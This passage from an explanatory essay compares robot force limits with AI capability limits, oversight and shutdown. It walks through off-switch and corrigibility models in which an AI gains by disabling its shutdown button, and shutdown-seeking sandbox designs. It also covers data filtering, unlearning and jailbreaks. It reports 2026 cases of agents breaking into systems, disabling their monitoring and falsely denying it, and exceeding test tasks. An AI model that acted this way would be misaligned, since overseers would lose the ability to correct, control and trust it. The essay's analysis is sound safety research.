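- **Heavy parts.** A 10 kg part that slips out of a gripper and falls one metre lands with about 98 joules of energy. This is about 13 times the kinetic energy of the arm in the earlier forearm example, which was moving at the highest speed the formula allowed.
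- **Eyes and throat.** Since a robot must never touch the eyes or larynx, there is no permitted force for an engineer to design to.

How badly a robot injures someone also depends on what is around it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in 2018. A worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check whether the adjustment had worked. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds a part in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull. A weaker arm would have pushed less hard, but testing only the arm's blunt surface would not have revealed the danger from the probe.

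This is why ISO now uses the word "collaborative" only for applications, not for robots. As Rosanne Jessop of Pilz Automation points out in Packaging News, a company can put the same robot in a fenced cell or in an open space. A buyer therefore can't assume that an arm is safe because it is sold as collaborative, and somebody has to assess the job it will do.

In *Working safely with collaborative robots*, Amin, Cockburn and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature for the Australian state of New South Wales and interviewed people who make, sell, use or study these robots. They found that companies were inconsistent in how they assessed risks and tested new tasks, settings and tools.

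The inconsistency probably has a lot to do with why people buy these robots. Small manufacturers often make many versions of a product in short runs, and they like robots that their existing staff can set up for a new job with little training. But a new job may involve a new gripper or a part with sharper corners, and then someone has to repeat hours of contact measurements. A company that changes jobs every week would be tempted to skip the measurements.

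### Robots that can fall on people

An arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safer when it stops, but a two-legged robot may not. It has to keep adjusting its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever made somebody press the emergency stop.

Limiting the motors' force would not solve this, because gravity supplies the energy. For example, a 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 cm releases about 470 joules, roughly 60 times the kinetic energy of the arm in the forearm example. Weaker motors could even make a fall more likely, since the robot needs strong legs to recover from a stumble.

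Companies are nevertheless starting to offer humanoids for work near people. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled the Digit 5, a factory and warehouse humanoid that can carry about 50 pounds (23 kg). Earlier models had to work behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the new one uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

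Kneeling is a sensible response because it removes much of the energy of a possible fall before the person is close. But it works only if the robot detects the person in time, whereas a weak arm protects even someone the robot has failed to detect. According to Claims Journal, legged humanoids are still less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar robots on wheels.

There is no finished international standard for these machines in factories. ISO's proposal for a new one, ISO 25785-1, listed the gaps in the existing rules. The standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM similarly says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the designers of existing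 standards had static, isolated machines in mind.

Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a member of the working group. In June 2026 the document was still a committee draft. According to ISO's summary, the draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, and leaves integrating the robots into particular applications to a separate Part 2. Since ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative, Part 1 will not be enough to show that a humanoid can safely share a particular warehouse aisle with people.

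Manufacturers are building humanoids without waiting for the standard. China's industry ministry counted more than 400 humanoid models in the country by July 2026, and the government wants to be able to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of the year. The ministry's plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

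Step 2 of the argument, that limiting force has worked for robots, is therefore too broad. Force limits plausibly cap how badly a robot can hurt someone on contact, if someone has checked the particular application, but they do not make a robot safe in general.

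## Why might a limit protect better than oversight and a stop button?

Stopping a robot works only if a person or sensor notices the problem, a person or program decides to act in time, the command reaches the machine, and halting is safe. Any of these conditions can fail. Where a force limit works, an arm built to be weak depends on none of them. This is the main reason step 4 of the argument puts limiting capability before oversight and shutdown.

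### What a stop needs

Even a stop that works perfectly takes time. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s when a sensor detects a hand in its path. If the control system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the arm covers 0.1 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the arm covers 0.1 m (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). The arm therefore travels 0.2 m after the detection, so it hits the hand if the hand was 0.15 m away.

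A person with a stop button would probably do worse than the automatic stop. If a second passes before the brakes engage, the arm travels 1.1 m. Slowing the arm helps a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.25 m/s, the arm travels only about 3 cm during an automatic stop. A speed limit therefore makes a collision less harmful and gives the stop a better chance of preventing one.

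Oversight of an AI can be too slow in the same way. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) say a company has lost control of its AI when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company might supervise its own coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with some independence. One of their concerns is a 30-minute monitoring delay. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time. Halting it afterwards would not restore a deleted backup or recall a confidential file it had sent to a stranger.

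Somebody also has to decide to stop the system. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents don't give any named person or body the authority to pause or restrict an AI already in use inside the company, though the documents do name someone who can expand its use. They acknowledge that companies may well have filled this gap internally, but outsiders can't check.

Relying on people to shut down a dangerous AI also requires them to judge it correctly and then act on that judgment, even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. An executive shutting down an AI that thousands of businesses use would need to be much surer than a factory worker pressing an emergency stop, since a mistaken press halts production for only a few minutes.

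Stopping a robot or an AI may not be safe either. A two-legged robot can fall over when it loses power, and an AI that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. A company or a country could also depend so heavily on an AI that switching it off would cause serious harm.

Oversight of AI agents sometimes failed in 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into another company's systems. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two later cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

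Oversight can still be useful despite these failures. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report for which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts, existing methods largely work well for today's systems. But they rely on properties that may not last, such as models doing much of their reasoning in text that people can read. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

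### How much harm is left over?

Unlike a successful stop, a limit usually lets some harm through. A force-limited arm can still bruise someone. Whether a limit is better depends on how much harm it lets through and how often each safeguard fails.

In a simple model, something goes wrong with a machine, which does harm H if nothing restrains it. A stop fails with probability q and otherwise prevents all harm, so the expected harm is qH. This assumption favors the stop, since the arm in the earlier example hit the hand even though its stop worked. A limit fails with probability r and otherwise reduces the harm to a small amount h, so the expected harm is (1 − r)h + rH.

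The table uses H = 1,000 and h = 1, with a stop that fails once in a hundred times.

| Safeguard | Chance that the limit fails | Expected harm per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only | – | 10 |
| Limit only | 0.1% | 2 |
| Limit only | 2% | 21 |
| Stop and limit | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Stop and limit | 2% | 0.21 |

A limit that fails once in a thousand times leaves a fifth as much harm as the stop, while one that fails once in fifty leaves about twice as much as the stop. They break even when r is about 0.9%, just under the stop's failure rate of 1%. In general, a limit has to fail less often than the stop to leave less harm, because it lets some harm through even when it works. It also has to be strict enough. If h were 10 or more in this example, even a limit that never failed would be no better than the stop.

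Robots can often meet these conditions. For a very weak arm, r is close to zero. For stronger arms, r depends on the safety function that enforces the limit, and by default the standard requires higher reliability for reduced speed than for the emergency stop.

Nobody has comparable numbers for AI. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability of losing control and decided against it. There is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, and no catastrophic case has happened yet, so there is no data from which to calculate a rate. Anyone who claims that limits on AI are safer than oversight therefore has to argue that limits will fail less often, without being able to measure how often either fails.

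The last two rows of the table, which favor using both safeguards, assume that the two fail independently. If a single fault disabled both once in a thousand times, the expected harm in the fourth row would rise from 0.02 to about 1. With a robot, that fault might be in a controller that both safeguards depend on. With an AI, the shared cause could be the AI's own ability, since a system that can get around its restrictions may also be able to evade the people and programs watching it.

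### When the machine can affect its own off switch

An ordinary robot arm doesn't plan around its emergency stop, so the stop is as likely to work on a strong arm as on a weak one. A capable AI may be able to influence whether people switch it off. It wouldn't need anything like a survival instinct to have a reason to do so, because an AI with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it once it is off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

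*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

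Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person overseeing it and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

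But people make mistakes. If the person in this example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to bypass her once e is above 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would do better to bypass her once e was above 5%. In this simplified version, the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be itself. The paper models a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and finds a similar trade-off. Its example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

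The toddler example is reasonable but a little worrying, because a very capable AI might regard most adults as the toddler, and might even be right about how often they make mistakes. The off-switch game therefore gives the least protection when an AI is confident and its work is hard for people to judge.

Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much doubt makes it less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds messages from the person to the robot and finds that she has no incentive to lie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the robot can learn what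 the person wants only from her choice. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) start from a harder case, in which the programmers may have given the AI the wrong goal. They call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must let them change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any AI it builds is corrigible too.

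They show how hard this is with a model in which an AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI tries to get the highest expected score. It receives one score for doing its task if the programmers don't press the button, and another for shutting down if they do. The hard part is choosing the shutdown score.

For example, suppose an AI gets 100 points for completing its task and 50 for shutting down, and there is a 20% chance that the programmers will press the stop button. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If it disables the button, it loses 5 points but removes the chance of being shut down, so it scores 95. The AI therefore disables the button, and would do the same for any shutdown score below 75. If the shutdown score is above 100, the AI gains by getting the programmers to press the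 button, possibly by doing something harmful.

In this example, any score between 75 and 100 is safe. But if the AI lost only 1 point by disabling the button, it would disable it for any score below 95. A more capable AI would presumably find ways to interfere with the button that lose fewer points, so the safe range would shrink as capability grew.

Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which means compensating the AI so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. It then gains nothing by preventing the press or causing it, but it also has no particular reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that shuts down on command, neither blocks nor provokes the command, passes this behaviour on to any AI it builds, and otherwise does its job. They knew of no solution that achieved all of this.

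It is unclear how well these models describe current AI. They assume an agent that maximises a definite score, but Conitzer notes that the goal in a language model's prompt is only one of the things that shape its output. In the two cases that ABC News describes, the agents weakened the monitoring after interpreting routine coding instructions as permission to do so. That could have been carelessness rather than a plan to stay in operation, although one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done.

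All this strengthens the case for a limit in one way, because an AI that really can't do something dangerous is like a very weak arm. It doesn't have to cooperate with anyone to be safe in that respect.

Soares and colleagues would not be satisfied with that. They think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an AI smarter than people might find a way around limits that looked solid to its designers. They compare relying on such limits to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. On this view, the AI's incentive to resist is the hazard that designers should remove, and a limit is more like a guard, which blocks a hazard but leaves it in place.

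This objection seems to apply most to a highly capable AI whose designers have only restricted its permissions, because it could use all of its ability to look for a way around those restrictions. The objection is weaker for an AI that lacks the ability, but it still means that r, like q, may grow as the AI becomes more capable.

### Why robots keep both

Force-limited robots keep their emergency stops because engineers can set a limit only for a hazard they have thought of. If a force-limited arm starts to spray hot glue, the force limit won't help, but a worker can press the stop button even if nobody predicted the problem. Similarly, an AI that can't help anyone make a weapon might still be very good at fraud, and its operators would want to be able to switch it off.

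Stops and limits tend to fail in different situations, so it helps to have both even if one protects better overall. A stop fails when a hazard develops too quickly or nobody notices it, and a limit fails when nobody foresaw the hazard.

Limits also need some oversight, because a limit that has failed unnoticed is worse than one everybody knows is missing. After AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, companies moved quickly to lock them down. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. Robot engineers already accept a version of this, which is why they use yearly inspections and checksums.

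AISI used both limits and oversight after agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests took action against real people that went beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring. It also reassessed how it designs the tests, then resumed most of its testing.

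### Letting dangerous capability trigger the shutdown

Most force-limited arms halt when they push too hard. Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that AI systems should shut down in a similar way when they become too capable.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and then making shutdown hard to reach. Developers worried that an AI will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break a cryptographic code, and promise the AI access in return for useful work. The AI's best option is then to do the work, unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. For an AI that should not have internet access, the developers could put the shutdown instructions on a website, so that it would shut itself down if it got online.

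Conitzer develops the idea further and compares it to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. His AI would have being shut down as its main goal and doing useful work as its second. It would run inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The developers would make the outer one as strong as they can. They would make the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that worries them is enough for the AI to break out of it and reach an off switch. If they are worried about manipulation, for example, they could include puzzles about what other people are thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person.

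The scheme is attractive because no person has to notice the danger or decide what to do about it. The AI would also have a reason to set off the alarm, whereas an AI with most other goals would have a reason to avoid it. Developers could use the scheme alongside other safety methods.

But an AI that places a high value on shutdown and can't reach the button might threaten people to make them press it. This is the problem that Soares and colleagues identified. Goldstein and Robinson think it is not so serious, partly because people who see an AI trying to overpower them could let it shut down. This is not very reassuring, since the AI would then have achieved its goal by threatening people.

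The AI could also learn a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. If it came to value pressing the button rather than being off, it might disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. Conitzer worries that an AI might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that their proposal doesn't really help with an AI that has dangerous goals and hides them during testing.

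Conitzer gives the conditions under which the safety valve would guarantee that developers never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building more capable AIs.

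He calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last may be the hardest to meet. Developers whose AI had just switched itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. The first is also demanding, because developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and provide a way out for each. A robot's force sensors can detect many kinds of contact, including some that its designers never imagined, but a puzzle about hacking will not detect an AI that has become dangerous in some other way.

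## Can an AI model be built to know and do less?

Developers could try to keep a model from ever gaining a dangerous ability, rather than have it switch itself off after it becomes too capable. Nick Bostrom called this "stunting" in *Superintelligence* (2014) and described two ways to do it. Developers can limit an AI's intellectual faculties, for example by running it on slow hardware with little memory, or they can limit the information it gets.

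Bostrom had doubts about limiting either an AI's intelligence or its information. An AI that is only slightly stunted might work out how to make itself more intelligent, while a heavily stunted one is just ordinary software. Stunting one AI also doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. He didn't expect a lack of information to hold back a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in virtually every field. If its developers taught it only about petroleum engineering, for instance, it might still infer a lot about them from its design.

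These doubts are serious for an AI much cleverer than its makers, but less so for weaker systems. Ordinary software can be very useful, and a model can be ignorant of one subject and good at the rest. It is therefore worth judging each proposal as engineers judge a force limit, by whether it holds no matter what the system or its user tries. A user can reword a request, retrain a copy of the model or supply the information it lacks. The model may also be able to work out things nobody taught it.

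### Holding a machine to human limits

The most literal version of stunting is "artificial stupidity". In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) want to limit an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle any kind of intellectual task, to human ability or less. They collected estimates of what a brain can do and turned some of them into design rules.

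| Faculty | Estimate for people | Proposed limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits | No more than 10 GB (8 × 10¹⁰ bits) |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Processing a complex image | Up to 0.1 seconds | An artificial delay |
| Choosing between options | Time grows with the uncertainty of the choice | A delay that grows in the same way |

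The storage limit is based on the size of Wikipedia. Its English text took up about 12 GB when compressed, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider it unsafe for an AI to carry that much human knowledge permanently. But a language model can easily fit in 10 GB. One with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs only about 3.5 GB if engineers store each one in four bits. A model of that size can learn a fair amount of biology relevant to weapons.

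Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also give the AI some human biases. They expect the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, to stop an AI from successfully planning a takeover. They expect functional fixedness, the habit of using objects only in familiar ways, to stop it from hacking. Both claims are hard to believe, since people have the same biases and still plan coups and break into computers.

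Human ability also seems to be the wrong limit for an AI. Engineers set force limits for robots below human strength, because a person can easily break someone's jaw. An AI with ordinary human abilities could commit fraud as well as an ordinary fraudster, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge several problems. A cap on the AI's own hardware achieves little if the AI can buy computing power online. Evolution did not necessarily make the brain efficient, so a machine that performs fewer operations than a brain could still think better. They also assume that the first AGI will imitate the brain, and they accept that a machine under such tight limits might not be generally intelligent. A later paper, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), compares artificial stupidity with a rival approach, "eternal creativity", which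 shares many of its short-term measures but differs fundamentally on long-term solutions.

### Unable or unwilling

Developers of today's models mostly rely on trained refusals instead of capability limits. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it behaves well and declines dangerous requests. The model keeps the ability to help with the requests it has been trained to decline.

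Users can sometimes get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick the model into answering. Anyone who has the model's weights, the parameters that make it up, can train the refusals away. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that safety abilities from fine-tuning can be fragile and presents filtering training data as a response.

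The AI researcher Kyle O'Brien points out that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with making one, even if it never refuses.

Testers can check whether a model is unable to do harm or only refuses to by removing its refusals before they test it. Robot engineers are similarly supposed to switch off ordinary speed limits before they measure contact forces. If a model becomes dangerous after a little retraining, it was already able to do harm.

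### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues needed to measure dangerous biological knowledge without spreading it. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism, whose answers are fairly harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the four options side by side.

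Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, and more than 90% of documents pass in this way.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove.

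*Deep Ignorance*, a summary from EleutherAI, a research group behind the project, reports a blocklist of about 6,000 terms and a collection of over 400 million documents. Looking up words takes so little computation that the whole filter added less than 1% to the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. An unfiltered model got about half of the original test right. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the options, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

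Next, the researchers tried to teach the missing biology back. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. The researchers also tried to strengthen the resistance by teaching the models false biology, but this failed and often raised their scores instead.

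Someone determined could still get further. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone equipped to run it could cheaply extend it. They think good training material would be harder to find than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A weak robot arm is similar, in that its owner could in principle fit bigger motors, but a limit is still worth having if only an expensive rebuild can remove it.

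### How much a filter misses, and how much it removes

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which describes work at the AI company Anthropic. They filtered training data to reduce a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its score on a test of this knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. They found no significant loss in other subjects, but did not test whether retraining could restore what the model had lost.

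Part of the difficulty is telling which documents are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues built catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. If one in every thousand of 400 million documents were hazardous, the classifier would still miss 8,000 of them.

A finer filter can reduce the waste. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about indoor farming could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters,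 predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The finer filter removed a little biology along with the medicine. The resulting model still answered medical questions, but badly, and in one answer it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Hendershot's caution that a design is safer only with respect to a particular hazard applies here, because a model with too little knowledge to help a poisoner may also misinform a patient.

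Refusals can reduce this problem, and they can be combined with filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They think this is because it only had to separate familiar from unfamiliar material, which is fairly easy.

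It is less clear whether filtering works on the most capable models, which are far larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford warn that a big enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Anthropic considered filtering as a protection against chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. An employee who works on preventing misuse said that removing only weapons information had fairly small effects. Removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists.

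The explanation included no figures, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly Anthropic tested the idea. It is still plausible. Much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary biology, and the people who first developed such weapons had to work out the rest from that. A model that reasons well enough could presumably do the same.

### When somebody supplies the missing information

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question together with its abstract. The filtered models did well, even though they had not learned the facts in training. An AI that can search the web may be able to find such facts without help.

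A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous information can still get that information from a search tool or a user's documents, much as a weak robot arm can still injure someone if it holds a knife. Developers therefore need to assess the model together with these sources, as engineers assess an arm together with its tool.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person can often look up the same things an AI can, so the AI may add little. This is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a model that can combine twenty papers and spot the mistake in a user's procedure, which is the kind of help a novice most needs.

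Developers can also make use of this weakness. A company that keeps its weights private could give trusted biologists the filtered model with a database of sensitive material, and give everyone else the filtered model alone. Rathi and Radford suggest a variant with two models, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so teaching the missing material back should be reasonably cheap for a developer. The limit would then protect against misuse by the public, but not by an approved user or anyone who stole the full model.

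Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text had less success, and some of their models became easier to trick. Rudeness doesn't depend on specialist knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

More ambitiously, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, suggest filtering out research on how an AI might deceive its overseers or recognise a test. This would aim to limit what the model could try, whereas filtering out weapons biology mainly limits what its users can do. It should also reduce the model's usefulness less, because few users need an AI that knows how its own monitoring works. But a model can still learn about deception from other text, such as detective novels, so the filter seems more likely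 to hide the details of a particular monitoring system than to prevent deception in general.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, while unlearning alters a finished model to suppress a chosen subject. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes random when it processes dangerous material and stays the same otherwise. Another method, circuit breaking, redirects the activity that dangerous material would normally produce.

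Unlearning has not proved durable. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, consistently undo existing protections against tampering. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not add the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

Shilov and colleagues tested several ways of removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. For each, they measured how much biology text it took for the model to match the biology knowledge of one trained on unfiltered data.

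| Method | Text needed to restore the biology (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles | 92 |
| Confining biology to a removable part of the model | 92 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, a compromise between filtering and unlearning. During training, text labelled as biology can change only a small reserved set of parameters, which the developers set to zero at the end. What the model learns from unlabelled biology text tends to collect in those parameters too, so labelling mistakes do less damage than in filtering. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 6%. The model had only 254 million parameters, so the numbers may differ for a leading model.

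Unlearning changes a model somewhat more deeply than training it to refuse, but the resulting model is still more like a strong robot arm set to a low speed than a weak arm.

Unlearning can still add protection to filtering. Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous passages in a prompt, which filtering could not do, and the two together withstood some attacks better than either did alone. But every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

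### Less general, or less independent

A model that knows no virology may still be able to break into computers, so some researchers want to limit broader properties than knowledge of one subject. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing those tasks very well).

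Aguirre considers AI systems much easier to manage if they lack autonomy, generality or high capability. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it is fairly weak, and a highly capable general model can be designed to do little on its own. He would use the law to steer companies towards such designs. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless, and in some cases personal criminal liability. Developers of systems that lack one of the properties could qualify for ordinary liability. He would add caps on training compute as a backstop.

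AI researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities used the same three properties to sort methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities. They suggest restricting how an AI can affect the world to limit its autonomy, and unlearning to limit its generality. For intelligence, they recommend matching the model to the job, since people often use AI for simple tasks, such as summaries, that don't require the best model available. They caution that these methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

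Limiting a model to a narrow task can come closest to giving a robot a weak arm. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cannot write a fraudulent email however someone words the request, because it never learned to write. A narrow model isn't necessarily safe within its own field, since a program for designing medicines might also design poisons. Unlearning, which removes a subject from a trained model, limits generality much less because a general model still has hundreds of other subjects left.

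A weak general model is also limited, because a clever prompt can bring out abilities it already has but can't make it as capable as a much stronger model. Its users can work around this limit by splitting a dangerous job into parts that look harmless and giving the hardest ones to a better model. A robot's force limit has no equivalent problem, because a worker can't easily add force from the stronger arm in the next work cell.

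Passivity is easier to undo, because a short program can turn a model that answers a question and stops into an agent. The program asks the model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. The limit lies in the surrounding software, so whoever controls that software can remove it, and companies have commercial reasons to do so.

Yoshua Bengio wants to build passivity deeper into the design. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would propose theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for their uncertainty. Bengio hopes that a system without goals of its own would have no reason to resist shutdown or deceive anyone. It could help with research and estimate whether another AI's proposed action was too dangerous to allow.

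Whether Bengio's design counts as a capability limit is debatable, because an AI with no goals lacks a reason to act, but not necessarily the ability. If the design worked, it would still answer the objection of Soares and colleagues to systems that want to resist their creators but cannot, because the AI would have no wish to resist.

A Scientist AI could still help a user do harm. If it understood viruses well enough to help cure diseases, it could probably also explain how to make a virus more dangerous, unless its developers restricted its answers. A user could also keep asking it which action would best achieve a goal, and carry out each answer. Filtering can keep a model from teaching its users about weapons, but it does little to restrain a model that has harmful goals of its own. A developer worried about both misuse by users and harmful goals in the model would need both kinds of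 limit.

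## Can the limit be placed on what an AI is able to reach?

Developers can also leave a model's capability unchanged and limit what it can reach, such as tools, permissions and money. This is the closest match to a force limit, and the comparison is easiest to test on a robot controlled by a capable AI.

### A force cap under an AI controller

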